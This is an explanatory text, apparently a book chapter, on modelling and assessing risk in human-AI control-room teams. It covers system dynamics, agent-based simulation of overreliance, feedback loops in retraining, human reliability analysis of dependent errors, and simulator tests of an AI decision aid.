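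To build such a model, engineers need the starting level of each stock, the size of the flows, the length of the delays and the strength of each link between them. They can get monthly alert counts and response times from alarm logs, and measure skill in simulator sessions. The strength of a link, such as how much distrust affects operators' responses, is much harder to measure, and modellers often have to assume it. The method is still well established in safety research. In *The Application of System Dynamics Modelling to System Safety Improvement*, Shire, Jun and Robinson reviewed 40 studies that used it.

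### The Westray mine

On 9 May 1992, methane and coal dust exploded in the Westray mine in Nova Scotia, Canada, killing 26 miners. *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster* (Cooke, 2002) models how the mine became so dangerous. A local power company had agreed to pay for up to 275,000 tonnes of coal a year whether or not it needed the coal, but owed nothing for coal the mine failed to deliver.

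In the model's central loop, incidents lead to more incidents. Incidents such as roof falls reduce the mine's capacity, so orders pile up. Managers then push harder for production and give safety less attention, conditions get worse, and miners take more risks. Experienced miners also leave, and their replacements know less about the dangers. Another loop counteracts this one, because more incidents also make managers and miners more careful.

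Cooke's simulations show that either loop can dominate. With one incident a week, each removing 1% of the mine's capacity, the incident rate rose for about two years before managers brought it down. It then fluctuated for several more years, although nothing outside the mine had changed. With four incidents a week, each removing 5%, the amplifying loop dominated. Capacity fell by two-thirds within about a year, managers hired growing numbers of inexperienced miners, and the incident rate grew without limit.

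Cooke then kept these heavy losses but almost removed the effect of production pressure on managers' commitment to safety, and the incident rate stayed under control. When Cooke only weakened the effect, the rate swung between 15 and 50 incidents a week in cycles of about three years. A manager who judged a safety campaign during one of the downswings would probably credit the campaign with an improvement that was about to reverse.

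Cooke took the causal links from the public inquiry into the Westray mine explosion, but had no data on the strength of many of them. The model also leaves out the mine's geology, which might have made the mine dangerous under any management. Cooke and Rohleder (2005) note in *A Conceptual Model of Operational Risk* that the same simulated production system can run safely or end in disaster, depending on the numbers chosen. Cooke's model is therefore useful for finding which link deserves attention, but it could not have predicted when the mine would explode.

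### Recurring patterns of decline

Several of Westray's loops also occur in other industries. *Archetypes for organizational safety* (Marais, Saleh and Leveson, 2006) describes six patterns that often lead to accidents. An earlier version, *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* (Marais and Leveson), illustrates them with cases.

One pattern is complacency. When close oversight lowers the accident rate, people conclude that they need less of it, and managers under budget pressure cut it. Accidents do not increase immediately, so the cut seems justified. NASA built a strong safety programme after a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts in 1967, then reduced it once managers regarded Space Shuttle flights as routine. The inquiry into the 1986 Challenger accident criticised this reasoning. Marais and Leveson recommend basing the level of oversight on the long-term trend in risk instead of the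 number of recent accidents.

Safety measures can also hide the problems they are meant to solve. An Air Force system had a relief valve and a backup that the operator was supposed to open if the first valve failed. The first valve stayed shut, but its indicator light came on because the light showed only that the valve had power. The operator left the backup closed, and the system exploded. According to Marais and Leveson, the engineers had been so confident in the backup that they had not examined the wiring.

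Other patterns develop more slowly. Technology can advance faster than engineers' understanding of its dangers. Managers may lower the goals of a safety programme that is slow to show results. After an accident, a plant may prevent an exact repeat without fixing the underlying cause, as when reviewers add another alarm to an overloaded display.

Discipline after incidents can teach staff to hide them. The number of near-collision reports tripled when the FAA gave pilots who filed them immunity from prosecution, then fell to about a sixth when it withdrew the immunity. An analyst who used these reports as data for a simulation would mistake the drop for a sudden improvement in safety.

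These patterns can help a modeller decide which loops to look for in a control room. But they come from organisations that had accidents or other safety problems, so a modeller can't tell from them how many organisations have the same loops and stay safe.

### Settings A and B, month by month

A small system dynamics model can show what happens when managers change an alert threshold and operators adapt. It uses the two threshold settings compared earlier. Setting A catches 95% of problems, but only 4.5% of its alerts are real. Setting B catches 80%, and 28.6% of its alerts are real.

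The stock in this model is the operators' response rate *r*, the share of true alerts that they act on. Assume that in the long run it depends on the positive predictive value *P*:

long-run response rate = *P* ÷ (*P* + 0.05)

Operators would then act on half of true alerts if 5% of all alerts were true. Each month, their response rate would move a fifth of the way from its current level to the long-run rate. Both rules are assumptions that nobody has measured in a control room.

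Under B the long-run response rate is 85%, so the team catches 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of problems, not counting those that operators notice without an alert. Then the team misses a serious event, and managers switch to A.

| Time since the switch to A | Response rate | Problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch (setting B) | 85% | 68% |
| Immediately after | 85% | 81% |
| 1 month | 78% | 74% |
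| 2 months | 72% | 68% |
| 3 months | 67% | 63% |
| 6 months | 57% | 55% |
| 12 months | 50% | 48% |
| Long run | 48% | 45% |

Detection improves at first because operators still respond as they did to B's alerts. After two months the gain has disappeared, and in the long run the team misses 55% of problems instead of 32%. If managers respond to the new misses by lowering the threshold again, they create an amplifying loop.

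A short trial would make the worse setting look better. Over the first three months, A catches 74% of problems on average, compared with 68% for B, and its running average stays ahead for five months. Managers would not see a clear warning in the monthly figures either. If each interval lasts one minute, a month has about 43 real problems, and chance alone would typically move the share caught by about seven points up or down. The steady month-to-month decline in the table is no larger than that.

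Switching back has the same difficulty. If managers return to B after operators have fully adapted to A, the share of problems caught drops at once from 45% to 38%. It rises to 44% after a month and passes 45% only in the second month. Managers who tried B for a month might therefore conclude that A was better. If operators regain trust more slowly than they lose it, the trial would have to be even longer.

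The result depends on the assumed response rule. If operators do not adapt at all, A keeps catching 81% and is the better setting. If they adapt half as fast, A's advantage lasts about four months instead of two, but the long-run result is the same. The constant of 0.05 matters more. If it were 0.01, so operators acted on half of true alerts even when only 1% of alerts were real, A would catch 78% in the long run and B 77%.

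Engineers would therefore need to know how operators respond when about one alert in 20 is real. The field study of air traffic conflict alerts can't show this, because a much larger share of its alerts were real, and the assumed rule predicts little change in the response rate in that range. It predicts a response rate of 91% if 53% of alerts are real and 86% if 30% are. A trial of setting A should track the response rate and continue until it stops falling.

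### Simulating individual operators

The model above uses the same response rate for all operators. Real operators may differ as much as the students in Schuler and Yang's experiment, most of whom ended up following either nearly all alerts or hardly any.

An agent-based simulation gives each simulated operator, or agent, its own trust and skill, along with rules for responding to events and to other agents. The computer runs the simulation many times with different random events. This method needs more detailed data than system dynamics, including how much operators differ, how each one changes after a hit or a false alarm, and who influences whom. System dynamics is usually the better choice for slow changes across an organisation, such as the effect of production pressure on training. Agent-based simulation is worth the extra work if the result depends on differences between people or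 on how they interact.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 agents who repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. Agents learn how good an answer was only if they check it, and they tend to overrate answers they accept unchecked. Biswas then made unchecked use more attractive to agents who saw others doing it. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the share of decisions in which agents checked the answer fell from 29% to almost zero as this social pull grew stronger. Sharing experiences of the AI made agents' trust more alike but left average over-reliance about the same.

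Biswas also derived a simplified version with identical agents. If *u* is the share who accept answers unchecked, *s* the social pull, *c* the advantage of being careful and *θ* how consistently agents choose the better option, then the group settles where

*u* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*θ*(*su* − *c*)))

When *θ* × *s* is greater than 4, this equation can have two stable solutions, one careful and one careless. A group could then suddenly become careless and stay that way even after the pull had weakened. In the full simulation, where agents differed, checking declined gradually rather than suddenly, which would be harder for managers to notice. A model based on averages can therefore get the direction of a change right but be wrong about how it happens.

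In another test, Biswas started with a group of agents that checked only 4% of the time. Making checks easier raised this to 12%, while letting agents see others check raised it to nearly 100%. This suggests that easier checks are a sensible first step in a control room but may not be enough if colleagues visibly skip them. However, the comparison was uneven because Biswas set up the test so that seeing others check influenced agents more than three times as strongly as seeing others skip checks. When seeing others check had a weaker effect, the group recovered only partially.

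Agent-based models can also simulate events that last only seconds. *Systemic accident risk assessment in air traffic by Monte Carlo simulation* covers an aircraft that taxis towards an active runway while its crew misunderstands the situation. *Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario* (Stroeve, Blom and Bakker, 2013) compares an agent-based model with an event tree, a diagram that branches at each success or failure. The two methods gave considerably different answers about how the performance of people and equipment affected the accident risk. In the agent-based model, the risk came from all the interactions together and could not be traced to individual operators or devices. The disagreement does not show which method is more accurate.

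### Retraining an AI on what operators did

When engineers retrain an alerting AI, they need to label past alerts as real or false. Operators' responses are a convenient source of labels, but those responses depend partly on the AI's earlier alerts. *When Predictions Shape Reality (2026)* calls this a model feedback loop. Control rooms can also have what it calls an outcome feedback loop, in which decisions change the outcome that the next version of the AI learns from.

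Once operators have adapted to setting A, they act on about 45 of the 95 true alerts it gives in 100,000 intervals and ignore the other 50. If engineers count an alert as real only when an operator acted on it and found a problem, the 50 ignored alerts are labelled as false alarms, and only 2.2% of alerts appear real instead of 4.5%. The next version, trained on these labels, gives similar problems lower scores and may not raise alerts for them, so operators get no chance to correct the mistake. This is the same loop as in the refinery's alarm filter, but here it starts with distrust.

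If engineers labeled alerts by whether damage followed, the 45 alerts that operators handled in time would probably count as false. The AI would then learn that dangerous conditions are harmless, when in fact operators had prevented the damage.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in hospitals. A model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will collapse, doctors treat the patient, and the collapse doesn't happen. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears. Scotland's health service had to consider this problem when developers prepared a new version of its score for predicting emergency hospital admissions, because family doctors could already see the previous version's scores and might be acting on them (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting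 emergency admission*).

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on such data. Suppose a pump has a 40% chance of failing if nobody maintains it, and maintenance staff do more work when its risk score *s* is higher, so that the chance of failure becomes

40% × (1 − 0.9 × *s*)

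The first version of the AI correctly scores the risk of failure at 40%. Staff act on that score and only 26% of such pumps fail, so the AI gives a score of 26% after retraining. Staff then do less, 31% fail, and the scores settle at about 29% with further retraining. That forecast is correct as long as staff keep responding in the same way. If a manager takes it as a measure of the pump's condition and cancels the maintenance, the risk of failure is 40%.

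The scores may also never settle. Suppose staff act only when the score is above 20%, and their work reduces the risk to 4%. The first version gives 40%, so they maintain the pump. The second gives 4%, so they leave it alone, and the third gives 40% again. Liley and colleagues prove that scores can converge or alternate in this way under more general conditions, and argue that neither result is desirable.

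Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the field in *Performative Prediction*, after predictions that influence what they predict. They worked out when repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that fits the data its own use produces. In general, the model's influence on the data must be small enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that when this influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic, and explains why retraining can settle by assuming that at least a small part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model. Pump wear measured at routine inspections, for example, could be independent of the model, provided that the AI does not decide which pumps staff inspect or maintain.

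A stable model can still do harm. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a group of patients. Doctors therefore withhold a treatment that might have saved some of them, the patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. Its predictions are accurate partly because doctors followed them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies when this can happen. It also finds that a model may be doing good even if it becomes worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of an AI in service.

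One remedy is a hold-out set, a group of cases for which nobody receives the AI's score, so that developers can see what happens without it. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) stresses that developers must create this group deliberately rather than use cases in which people saw the score and did nothing, because those cases differ from the ones in which people acted.

A nuclear plant can't withhold important alerts to get better data. It could use a hold-out set for minor equipment or, if it has several similar units, introduce the AI in some first. For serious alerts, engineers could check a random sample of those ignored or hidden against the process record, which would correct the labels of real problems that operators missed. To label problems that operators prevented, they could rerun the event in a process simulator without the operator's action. Computer security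 has the same need, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* finds that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to feed analysts' decisions back into alert settings without gradually hiding too many alerts.

### Checking a simulation against reality

Modellers usually begin by asking people who know the work whether the model's structure is right, which is a useful but limited check. Rozenes, Fux and colleagues (2024), in *Novel ways to analyse and cope alert-fatigue phenomenon in intensive care units*, validated a system dynamics model through interviews and questionnaires with hospital staff. In their simulation, combining related alerts reduced them from about 49 to 34 an hour. Staff could confirm that the model described their ward, but Rozenes, Fux and colleagues assumed that fewer interventions would mean less fatigue,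 so the simulation could not show whether staff would be less fatigued.

Another way to check a model is to run it under extreme conditions. Cooke ran the mine model with one miner at the start and no incidents. The simulated managers provided hardly any training because nothing went wrong, and they eventually needed 85 miners. When there were a few incidents, they trained people properly and needed only 69. The result is plausible, but many different models could pass the same test.

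Modellers can also check whether a simulation reproduces known behaviour. When Biswas's simulated agents check an AI's answers, they lose trust in a poor AI and gain trust in a good one, as people do in experiments. Biswas presents this match as a plausibility check and does not claim that the effect sizes are right. Simulations of skill have even less data behind them. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems (2026)* describes its rules for learning and forgetting as deliberately stylised, and leaves comparison with long-term human data to future research.

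A model that fits real data well can still mislead if the data cover too short a period. Suppose operators' response rate falls from 85% to 78% in the first month after a switch to setting A. In the model above, the rate moves a fifth of the remaining distance to 48% each month. A second model, in which it moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 10% each month, predicts the same first month. After three months the two models predict 67% and 65%, a difference far too small to detect with about 40 true alerts a month. But in the long run the team catches 45% of problems in the first model and less than 10% in the second.

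Engineers should therefore run the simulation with every set of assumptions that fits their data and report the range of results. If A is worse than B under all of them, the decision is easy even though the exact loss is unknown. If the ranking depends on the assumptions, the engineers at least know what to measure next. They should also record the model's forecast for the next six months before the data arrive, because a modeller who already knows the outcome can usually adjust the assumptions to fit it.

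## Estimating risk when human and AI errors depend on each other

A simulation can show whether a risk is rising or falling, and STPA can find unsafe interactions but doesn't assign them probabilities. Regulators usually also want to know how often to expect an accident. Engineers estimate this with probabilistic risk assessment, using the probabilities of initiating events and later failures. When an operator checks an AI's work, the estimate depends heavily on whether the two tend to be wrong at the same time, and there is little data on that.

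### A short event tree

Bye cites three questions that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Analysts often work through them with an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail.

Suppose the plant with 12 small leaks a year uses an AI to name the leaking pipe, and the AI is wrong in 6% of cases. An operator checks the diagnosis, and an operator working alone would miss the error 5% of the time. If the crew isolates the wrong pipe, the leak continues until an automatic system shuts the plant down, and that system fails once in 1,000 demands.

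| Path through the tree | Calculation | Leaks per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 12 × 0.94 | 11.28 |
| AI is wrong, operator notices | 12 × 0.06 × 0.95 | 0.68 |
| AI is wrong, operator misses it, shutdown works | 12 × 0.06 × 0.05 × 0.999 | 0.036 |
| AI is wrong, operator misses it, shutdown fails | 12 × 0.06 × 0.05 × 0.001 | 0.000036 |

The last path leads to one serious accident in about 28,000 years. A fuller tree would include cases in which the operator overrules a correct diagnosis. The AI and the operator fail together in 6% × 5% = 0.3% of leaks only if their errors are independent, meaning that the operator has the same 5% chance of being wrong whether or not the AI is wrong.

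### Where the human error probabilities come from

The 5% would come from human reliability analysis, the part of the assessment that estimates human error probabilities. In SPAR-H, a method the NRC published in 2005, the analyst starts from a standard probability of 1% for a wrong diagnosis or 0.1% for a wrong action. The analyst then rates eight conditions: the time available, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating multiplies the starting probability by a set factor. The factor for a highly complex diagnosis is 5, which raises the 1% to the 5% in the example.

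Misleading instruments have a multiplier of 50. Together the two would give 250%, which is impossible, so the analyst uses a formula that keeps the result below 100%:

0.01 × 250 ÷ (0.01 × 249 + 1) = 72%

If a drifting sensor has misled the AI and the operator relies on the same sensor, the operator's error probability is much closer to 72% than to 5%.

SPAR-H analysts also judge whether one human error makes the next more likely. They consider whether the same crew performs both actions, how close together the actions are in time and place, and whether the crew gets new information in between. These conditions can let a crew's misunderstanding of the plant persist. Two errors are not dependent merely because they occur in the same accident sequence. A reading that corrects the crew's misunderstanding can remove the dependence.

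Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describe a newer NRC method. The analyst breaks the crew's job into critical tasks and asks how people could fail to detect something, understand it, decide what to do or carry out the action. This gives a probability *P*_c of error even with enough time. A separate probability *P*_t covers running out of time, and the two combine as

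human error probability = 1 − (1 − *P*_c) × (1 − *P*_t)

Suppose a crew typically needs 10 minutes to diagnose and isolate a leak and has 15. With the spread of times that NRC guidance recommends, *P*_t, the chance of running out of time, is about 7%. If *P*_c, the chance of an error despite having enough time, is 5%, the crew fails about 12% of the time. If a compulsory check of the AI's answer adds two minutes, *P*_t rises to 21%, so the crew fails more often even if the check prevents every wrong diagnosis.

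Existing models rate dependence by what two actions have in common, such as personnel or location, as Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022) explain in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis*. In the newer method, IDHEAS, the analyst instead asks how failure of the first action changes the situation in which people perform the next. A wrong diagnosis from the AI might send a worker to the wrong pipe, which uses up time and raises *P*_t. It might also give the operator a plausible explanation for odd readings, which raises *P*_c.

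### Adding dependence to the example

Analysts still mostly put numbers on dependence with formulas from THERP, a 1983 handbook method. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five formulas are all versions of one. If *k* is the chance of failing the second task when the two are independent, and *a* is the degree of dependence, then after a failure of the first task

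chance of failing the second = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

THERP sets *a* at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. In the leak example, *k* is 5%. The result is the probability that the human fails when the AI has failed, and multiplying it by the AI's 6% failure rate gives the share of leaks in which both fail.

| Dependence | Operator misses the AI's error | Both fail | One serious accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
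| None | 5% | 0.3% | 28,000 years |
| Low | 9.8% | 0.6% | 14,000 years |
| Moderate | 18.6% | 1.1% | 7,500 years |
| High | 52.5% | 3.2% | 2,600 years |
| Complete | 100% | 6% | 1,400 years |

The choice of level changes the accident frequency by up to a factor of 20, even though separate tests of the AI and the operator would give the same two error rates in every row.

These THERP formulas were written for tasks that people perform, so applying them to an AI and a person is an extension. An analyst can still use the five levels as a scale, but questions about a shared crew or location mean little for software. It is more useful to ask which readings the AI and the operator both depend on, and whether the operator sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion.

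The formulas are not well founded even for people. Yang and Park point out that the values of *a* had no documented basis and that the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from the errors of student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. They used students because professionals hardly ever made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For eight example pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, far above THERP's "low" level. But each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed both actions. In one pair, five students failed the first action and one of them also failed the second, which gave an estimate of 20%.

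The calculation also assumed that students would fail an independent action only 0.1% of the time, a standard SPAR-H value, but they had failed the first action in these pairs 6–33% of the time. If their independent failure rate for the second action in that one pair were 20%, the estimated dependence would be zero. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary, and it is stronger evidence for testing the old values than for concluding that they are too low.

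### Modelling the causes of dependence

An analyst can also model what makes the errors coincide instead of choosing a level of dependence. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, distinguish three relations between human errors. One task may arise only after a certain outcome of another, which the event tree already shows. Errors in two tasks may share a cause, such as a confusing procedure. Failure at one task may also worsen the conditions for the next, for example by adding stress.

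In Cheng and colleagues' case study, operators must open relief valves by hand after a plant loses power. A network of probabilities links stress and teamwork to each kind of error. When the crew communicates successfully while following the procedure, the network lowers the probability that teamwork is poor, which reduces the chance that someone then works on the wrong valve from 0.0457% to 0.0447%. The true fall is even smaller, because they set the probability of success in Bayes' rule to 1, while their figures imply about 0.987.

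A failure would be far more informative. Based on the same figures, a miscommunication would raise the probability of poor teamwork from 44% to 60% and the probability of high stress from 33% to 79%. An analyst who has seen one error should therefore expect others, even if the first did not cause them.

EPRI's new method adds the shared cause of several human errors to the risk model as a separate event. Traditional analysis can produce tens of thousands of combinations of human errors to evaluate, according to *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026). EPRI's analysts instead group actions that one misunderstanding could defeat, briefly describe how this would happen, and estimate its probability. In April 2026, reviewers found no fundamental flaw in the method but asked for better documentation of its technical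 basis.

Suppose a drifting sensor misleads both the AI and the operator in 1% of leaks, and their other errors are independent. If the AI's total error rate is 6% and the operator's is 5%, both fail in about 1.2% of leaks. Halving the AI's other errors would reduce this only to 1.1%, whereas giving the operator a separate sensor could prevent most of these joint failures. The plant could not have identified this fix from a general label such as "moderate dependence".

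Thornsbury and colleagues also guard against implausibly small results. If three operators checked the AI in turn and each independently missed 5% of its errors, the AI and all three operators would fail together in 0.00075% of leaks. But the whole crew might be working on the wrong problem. EPRI recommends a value of 0.05% for this possibility when other causes seem negligible and there is less than an hour to recover, which is 67 times as high.

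### Why one estimate does not last

Even a careful estimate may describe the team only as it was on the day of the assessment, because error rates change with trust and practice. Suppose that after some years operators have lost enough practice to miss 20% of errors when working alone, and trust the AI enough that dependence has gone from low to high. The operators and the AI then both fail in 3.6% of leaks instead of 0.6%. A SPAR-H analyst might not notice the loss of practice, because the method has only a few ratings for experience and a gradual decline doesn't change the estimate until someone lowers the rating.

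These figures are invented, and the change could also be an improvement. Operators who learn where an AI is unreliable, as air traffic controllers do with their tools, may catch more of its errors.

The AI and the operator also share causes of error, including some that have nothing to do with trust. Suppose one leak in ten has unusual symptoms. The AI is wrong on 42% of these and 2% of the others, which is 6% overall. The operator alone would be wrong on 32% and 2%, or 5% overall. Even if neither influences the other, they fail together in

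0.9 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.42 × 0.32 = 1.4%

of leaks, more than four times the independent figure. Cheng and Mosleh (2025), in *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis*, say that dependence often stems from shared organisational or design factors, which researchers have not explored enough. An understaffed maintenance department, for example, could leave both the AI's sensors and the operator's gauges poorly calibrated.

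Assessments also change the systems they describe. Thornsbury and colleagues want their findings to lead to better training and procedures, after which analysts can refine the estimate. But if managers decide from the favourable 0.3% estimate that the crew needs one fewer operator, the person who checks the AI will have other work to do, and the 5% figure will no longer apply. Repeating the assessment until the design stops changing would solve this problem.

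Finally, the available data come from operators who worked without an AI or with its previous version, and may not describe those who use the new one. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce high-quality data and continued reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent problems. The plant would also need many years to collect enough data of its own. With 12 leaks a year and a joint failure rate of 0.3%, the AI and the operator would fail together about once in 28 years, and the plant would probably have updated the AI many times by then.

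An operator may check an AI's output less carefully after the AI has worked well for a year. Pumps also become less reliable as they wear out, and analysts revise their failure rates from maintenance records, but a pump does not become less reliable because the pump next to it has worked well. An estimate for a human-AI team therefore needs an expiry date, and the analyst has to revise the dependence between human and AI errors as well as the separate error rates.

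### Whether AI needs new methods

Bye argues that assessors can keep their existing principles. The safety requirements stay the same whatever the technology, and a plant still needs probabilistic risk assessment to show how safe it is. Digital controls and automation may already have created new failure modes, but Bye suggests that AI may add no others, because the human's role towards the technology matters, not how engineers built it. Most modern methods start from the human, so analysts could still use them.

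This is convincing as long as the analyst describes failures from the operator's side. "The operator accepts a wrong diagnosis" applies whether the diagnosis came from a faulty conventional program or a language model. Analysts can also extend existing methods. EPRI's older approach had no category for a crew that sets the wrong priorities, and its engineers added one without rebuilding the method.

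The case for new methods is stronger for estimating error probabilities. A language model can give a fluent but false reason for its diagnosis, and may answer differently when the operator asks again. The older automation behind existing error data is unlikely to do either, and both could affect how often an operator accepts a mistake. A supplier could also introduce the same error at several plants on the same day with one update, which an analyst who starts from a single crew would probably overlook. Bye raises the possibility of common causes that nobody is thinking about yet.

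Analysts can reasonably keep the event tree and the description of the operator's tasks, but they have much less reason to reuse old error probabilities or levels of dependence without testing them on crews that use the AI.

### Updating the estimate during operation

In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a system for digital nuclear control rooms that recalculates error probabilities while the crew is working. It first identifies the event from plant data and finds the screens and buttons that the operator needs for each step of the procedure. A computer model of human thinking then simulates the operator, including the time it takes to search a screen or remember a value, which gives *P*_t. A language model rates the working conditions to estimate *P*_c, following IDHEAS-ECA. If the combined risk is above a limit, the system may only suggest actions, which the operator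 must approve.

An earlier system, HUNTER, also connects a virtual operator to a simulated plant, but Xiao and colleagues say analysts have to program each procedure by hand. Automating that work would make the estimate easier to update when procedures or screens change.

In a test of NuHF-Claw, graduate students carried out a reactor shutdown on a simulator. The paper gives the number of participants as three when describing the experiment and six when discussing the results. Predicted task times closely matched the students' recorded cursor movements, and predicted workload agreed with their questionnaires. These are useful checks of two inputs, but the experiment did not test whether the calculated error probabilities were right or whether the system reduced errors. The students also used a verification card that eliminated skipped steps, so the experiment could not show whether the system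 predicts them.

The system requires the operator's approval when it predicts that the operator is overloaded or likely to make a mistake, which is when approval gives the least protection. Calling in a second person would make more sense. The risk estimate also relies on AI and plant data, so a drifting sensor could distort both the diagnosis and the risk estimate while misleading the operator. Operators who see a low risk estimate may then check less. The language model alone can take up to 150 seconds, which may be acceptable for a slow leak but not when the crew must respond within a minute.

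For now, a plant can update its estimate more simply by repeating the assessment at set intervals with recent results from its own crews. This would detect a gradual loss of practice, but not whether a crew is overloaded during a particular shift.

### Reporting the estimate

A report that gives the risk as "0.3%" hides the assumption that matters most. For the leak example, an analyst could write:

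*The crew will act on a wrong diagnosis in 0.6% to 3.2% of leaks, which corresponds to one serious accident in 2,600 to 14,000 years. The range covers low to high dependence between the AI and the operator. We have no evidence that their errors are independent.*

The analyst should give reasons for both ends of the range. Low dependence might be plausible because the operator takes a separate reading, and high dependence because the operator has already seen the AI's answer. The report should also explain that the range reflects ignorance about dependence, not year-to-year variation in the risk. Uncertainty about the 6%, the 5% and the shutdown system would widen the range.

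The assumptions should be specific enough for someone to notice when they stop being true. Here they would include the version of the AI, the kinds of leak, the size of the crew, the time available and the source of each error rate. The estimate would no longer be valid if

- the supplier updates the AI, or engineers change its sensors or the alarm settings
- managers reduce the crew or give the operator who checks the AI other work
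- the AI starts to misdiagnose clearly more than 6% of leaks
- operators miss more than about half of the AI's errors in simulator exercises, since the upper end of the range assumes 53%
- the agreed date for a new assessment passes.

Whoever approves the system can then compare the whole range with the limit. If one accident in 2,600 years is acceptable, the exact level of dependence does not affect the decision. With a limit of one in 10,000 years, the level does affect the decision, so the plant should measure the dependence or reduce it, for instance with a separate sensor, before the crew starts using the AI.

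## Testing the crew and the AI together, then monitoring them in service

The risk estimate for the leak aid depends heavily on how many of the AI's errors the crew catches. To measure this, a plant has to test crews and the AI together in a simulator and cause the AI to make errors. Managers have to keep measuring after the AI enters service, because crews' behaviour changes as they get used to it.

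### Designing the test

If the aid works perfectly in every scenario, the test cannot show how crews cope when it fails, which was one objection to the main nuclear simulator experiment on automation. A test of the leak aid should include at least these situations:

- The aid names the right pipe.
- The aid names the wrong pipe because a sensor has drifted, and nothing on its screen suggests an error.
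- The aid goes blank halfway through a diagnosis.
- The aid is out of service from the start.
- The leak begins during an alarm flood.

The participants should be licensed operators in their usual crews and roles, with as much training on the aid as they would get before using it in service. The test team should write down what counts as a pass before the first run, so that it can't later choose whichever measure happened to improve. A pass might require every crew to isolate the right pipe or shut the plant down within 15 minutes, even when the aid is wrong.

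The most important result is what happened to the plant. Response time, workload and situation awareness help to explain that result and can show that a crew only just succeeded. Workload is usually measured with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, in which people rate six things after a task, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. To measure situation awareness, researchers can ask people to rate their own afterwards (SART) or question them about the plant during the run (SPAM).

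Self-ratings should be paired with a second measure, because both students and operators in an NRC reanalysis of simulator data rated their workload lower than physiological measures suggested.

Each crew should also handle similar leaks in the present control room. Half the crews should start there and half with the new system, so that practice does not favour either. If the new system also has better alarms or screens, the team should test those without the AI as well, or it may credit the AI with their benefits.

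### The formaldehyde plant experiments

A European research network, Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems, compared an AI aid with simpler kinds of support in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the set-up. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and they had 30 to 45 minutes of training. The researchers divided them equally into four groups:

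- paper procedures and alarms without priorities
- paper procedures and prioritised alarms
- on-screen procedures and prioritised alarms
- on-screen procedures, prioritised alarms and the AI aid.

Each group differs from the one before it in a single feature, so the last two groups show what the AI adds.

Every participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the third, a cooling fault set off an alarm flood. Only a field worker could repair the fault, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime. Everyone did the scenarios in this order, so the effects of difficulty, practice and tiredness can't be separated.

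Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explain how the aid works. Its core is an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links faults, readings, actions and costs. The diagram projects the tank's state ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps and scores each possible action *a*:

expected value of *a* = Σ P(*h* | readings) × *U*(*a*, *h*)

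Here *h* stands for each possible state of the plant, and *U* is the value of taking action *a* in that state. A tank explosion, for instance, counts as a loss of about $1 million. The aid recommends the action with the highest expected value.

The diagram can handle only ranges, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which learned by trial and error, narrows the range to one figure, such as 5.6. If that figure falls outside the range, the aid shows the range instead. This keeps the advice within what the physical model supports, even though the second program is the hardest part of the aid to inspect.

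### What the AI changed

Participants with the AI acted much sooner. In the first scenario, they switched the nitrogen valve to manual after 107 seconds on average, compared with 276 seconds for the group with the same screens but no AI. In the second scenario, the averages were 63 and 267 seconds. In the alarm flood, participants with the AI took their first control action after 117 seconds on average, compared with 190 seconds for those without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

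Whether the AI prevented failures is much less clear. Almost everyone succeeded in the first scenario, which left little room for improvement. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) averaged results across the three scenarios and found that plant recovery and consequences were nearly the same with and without the AI.

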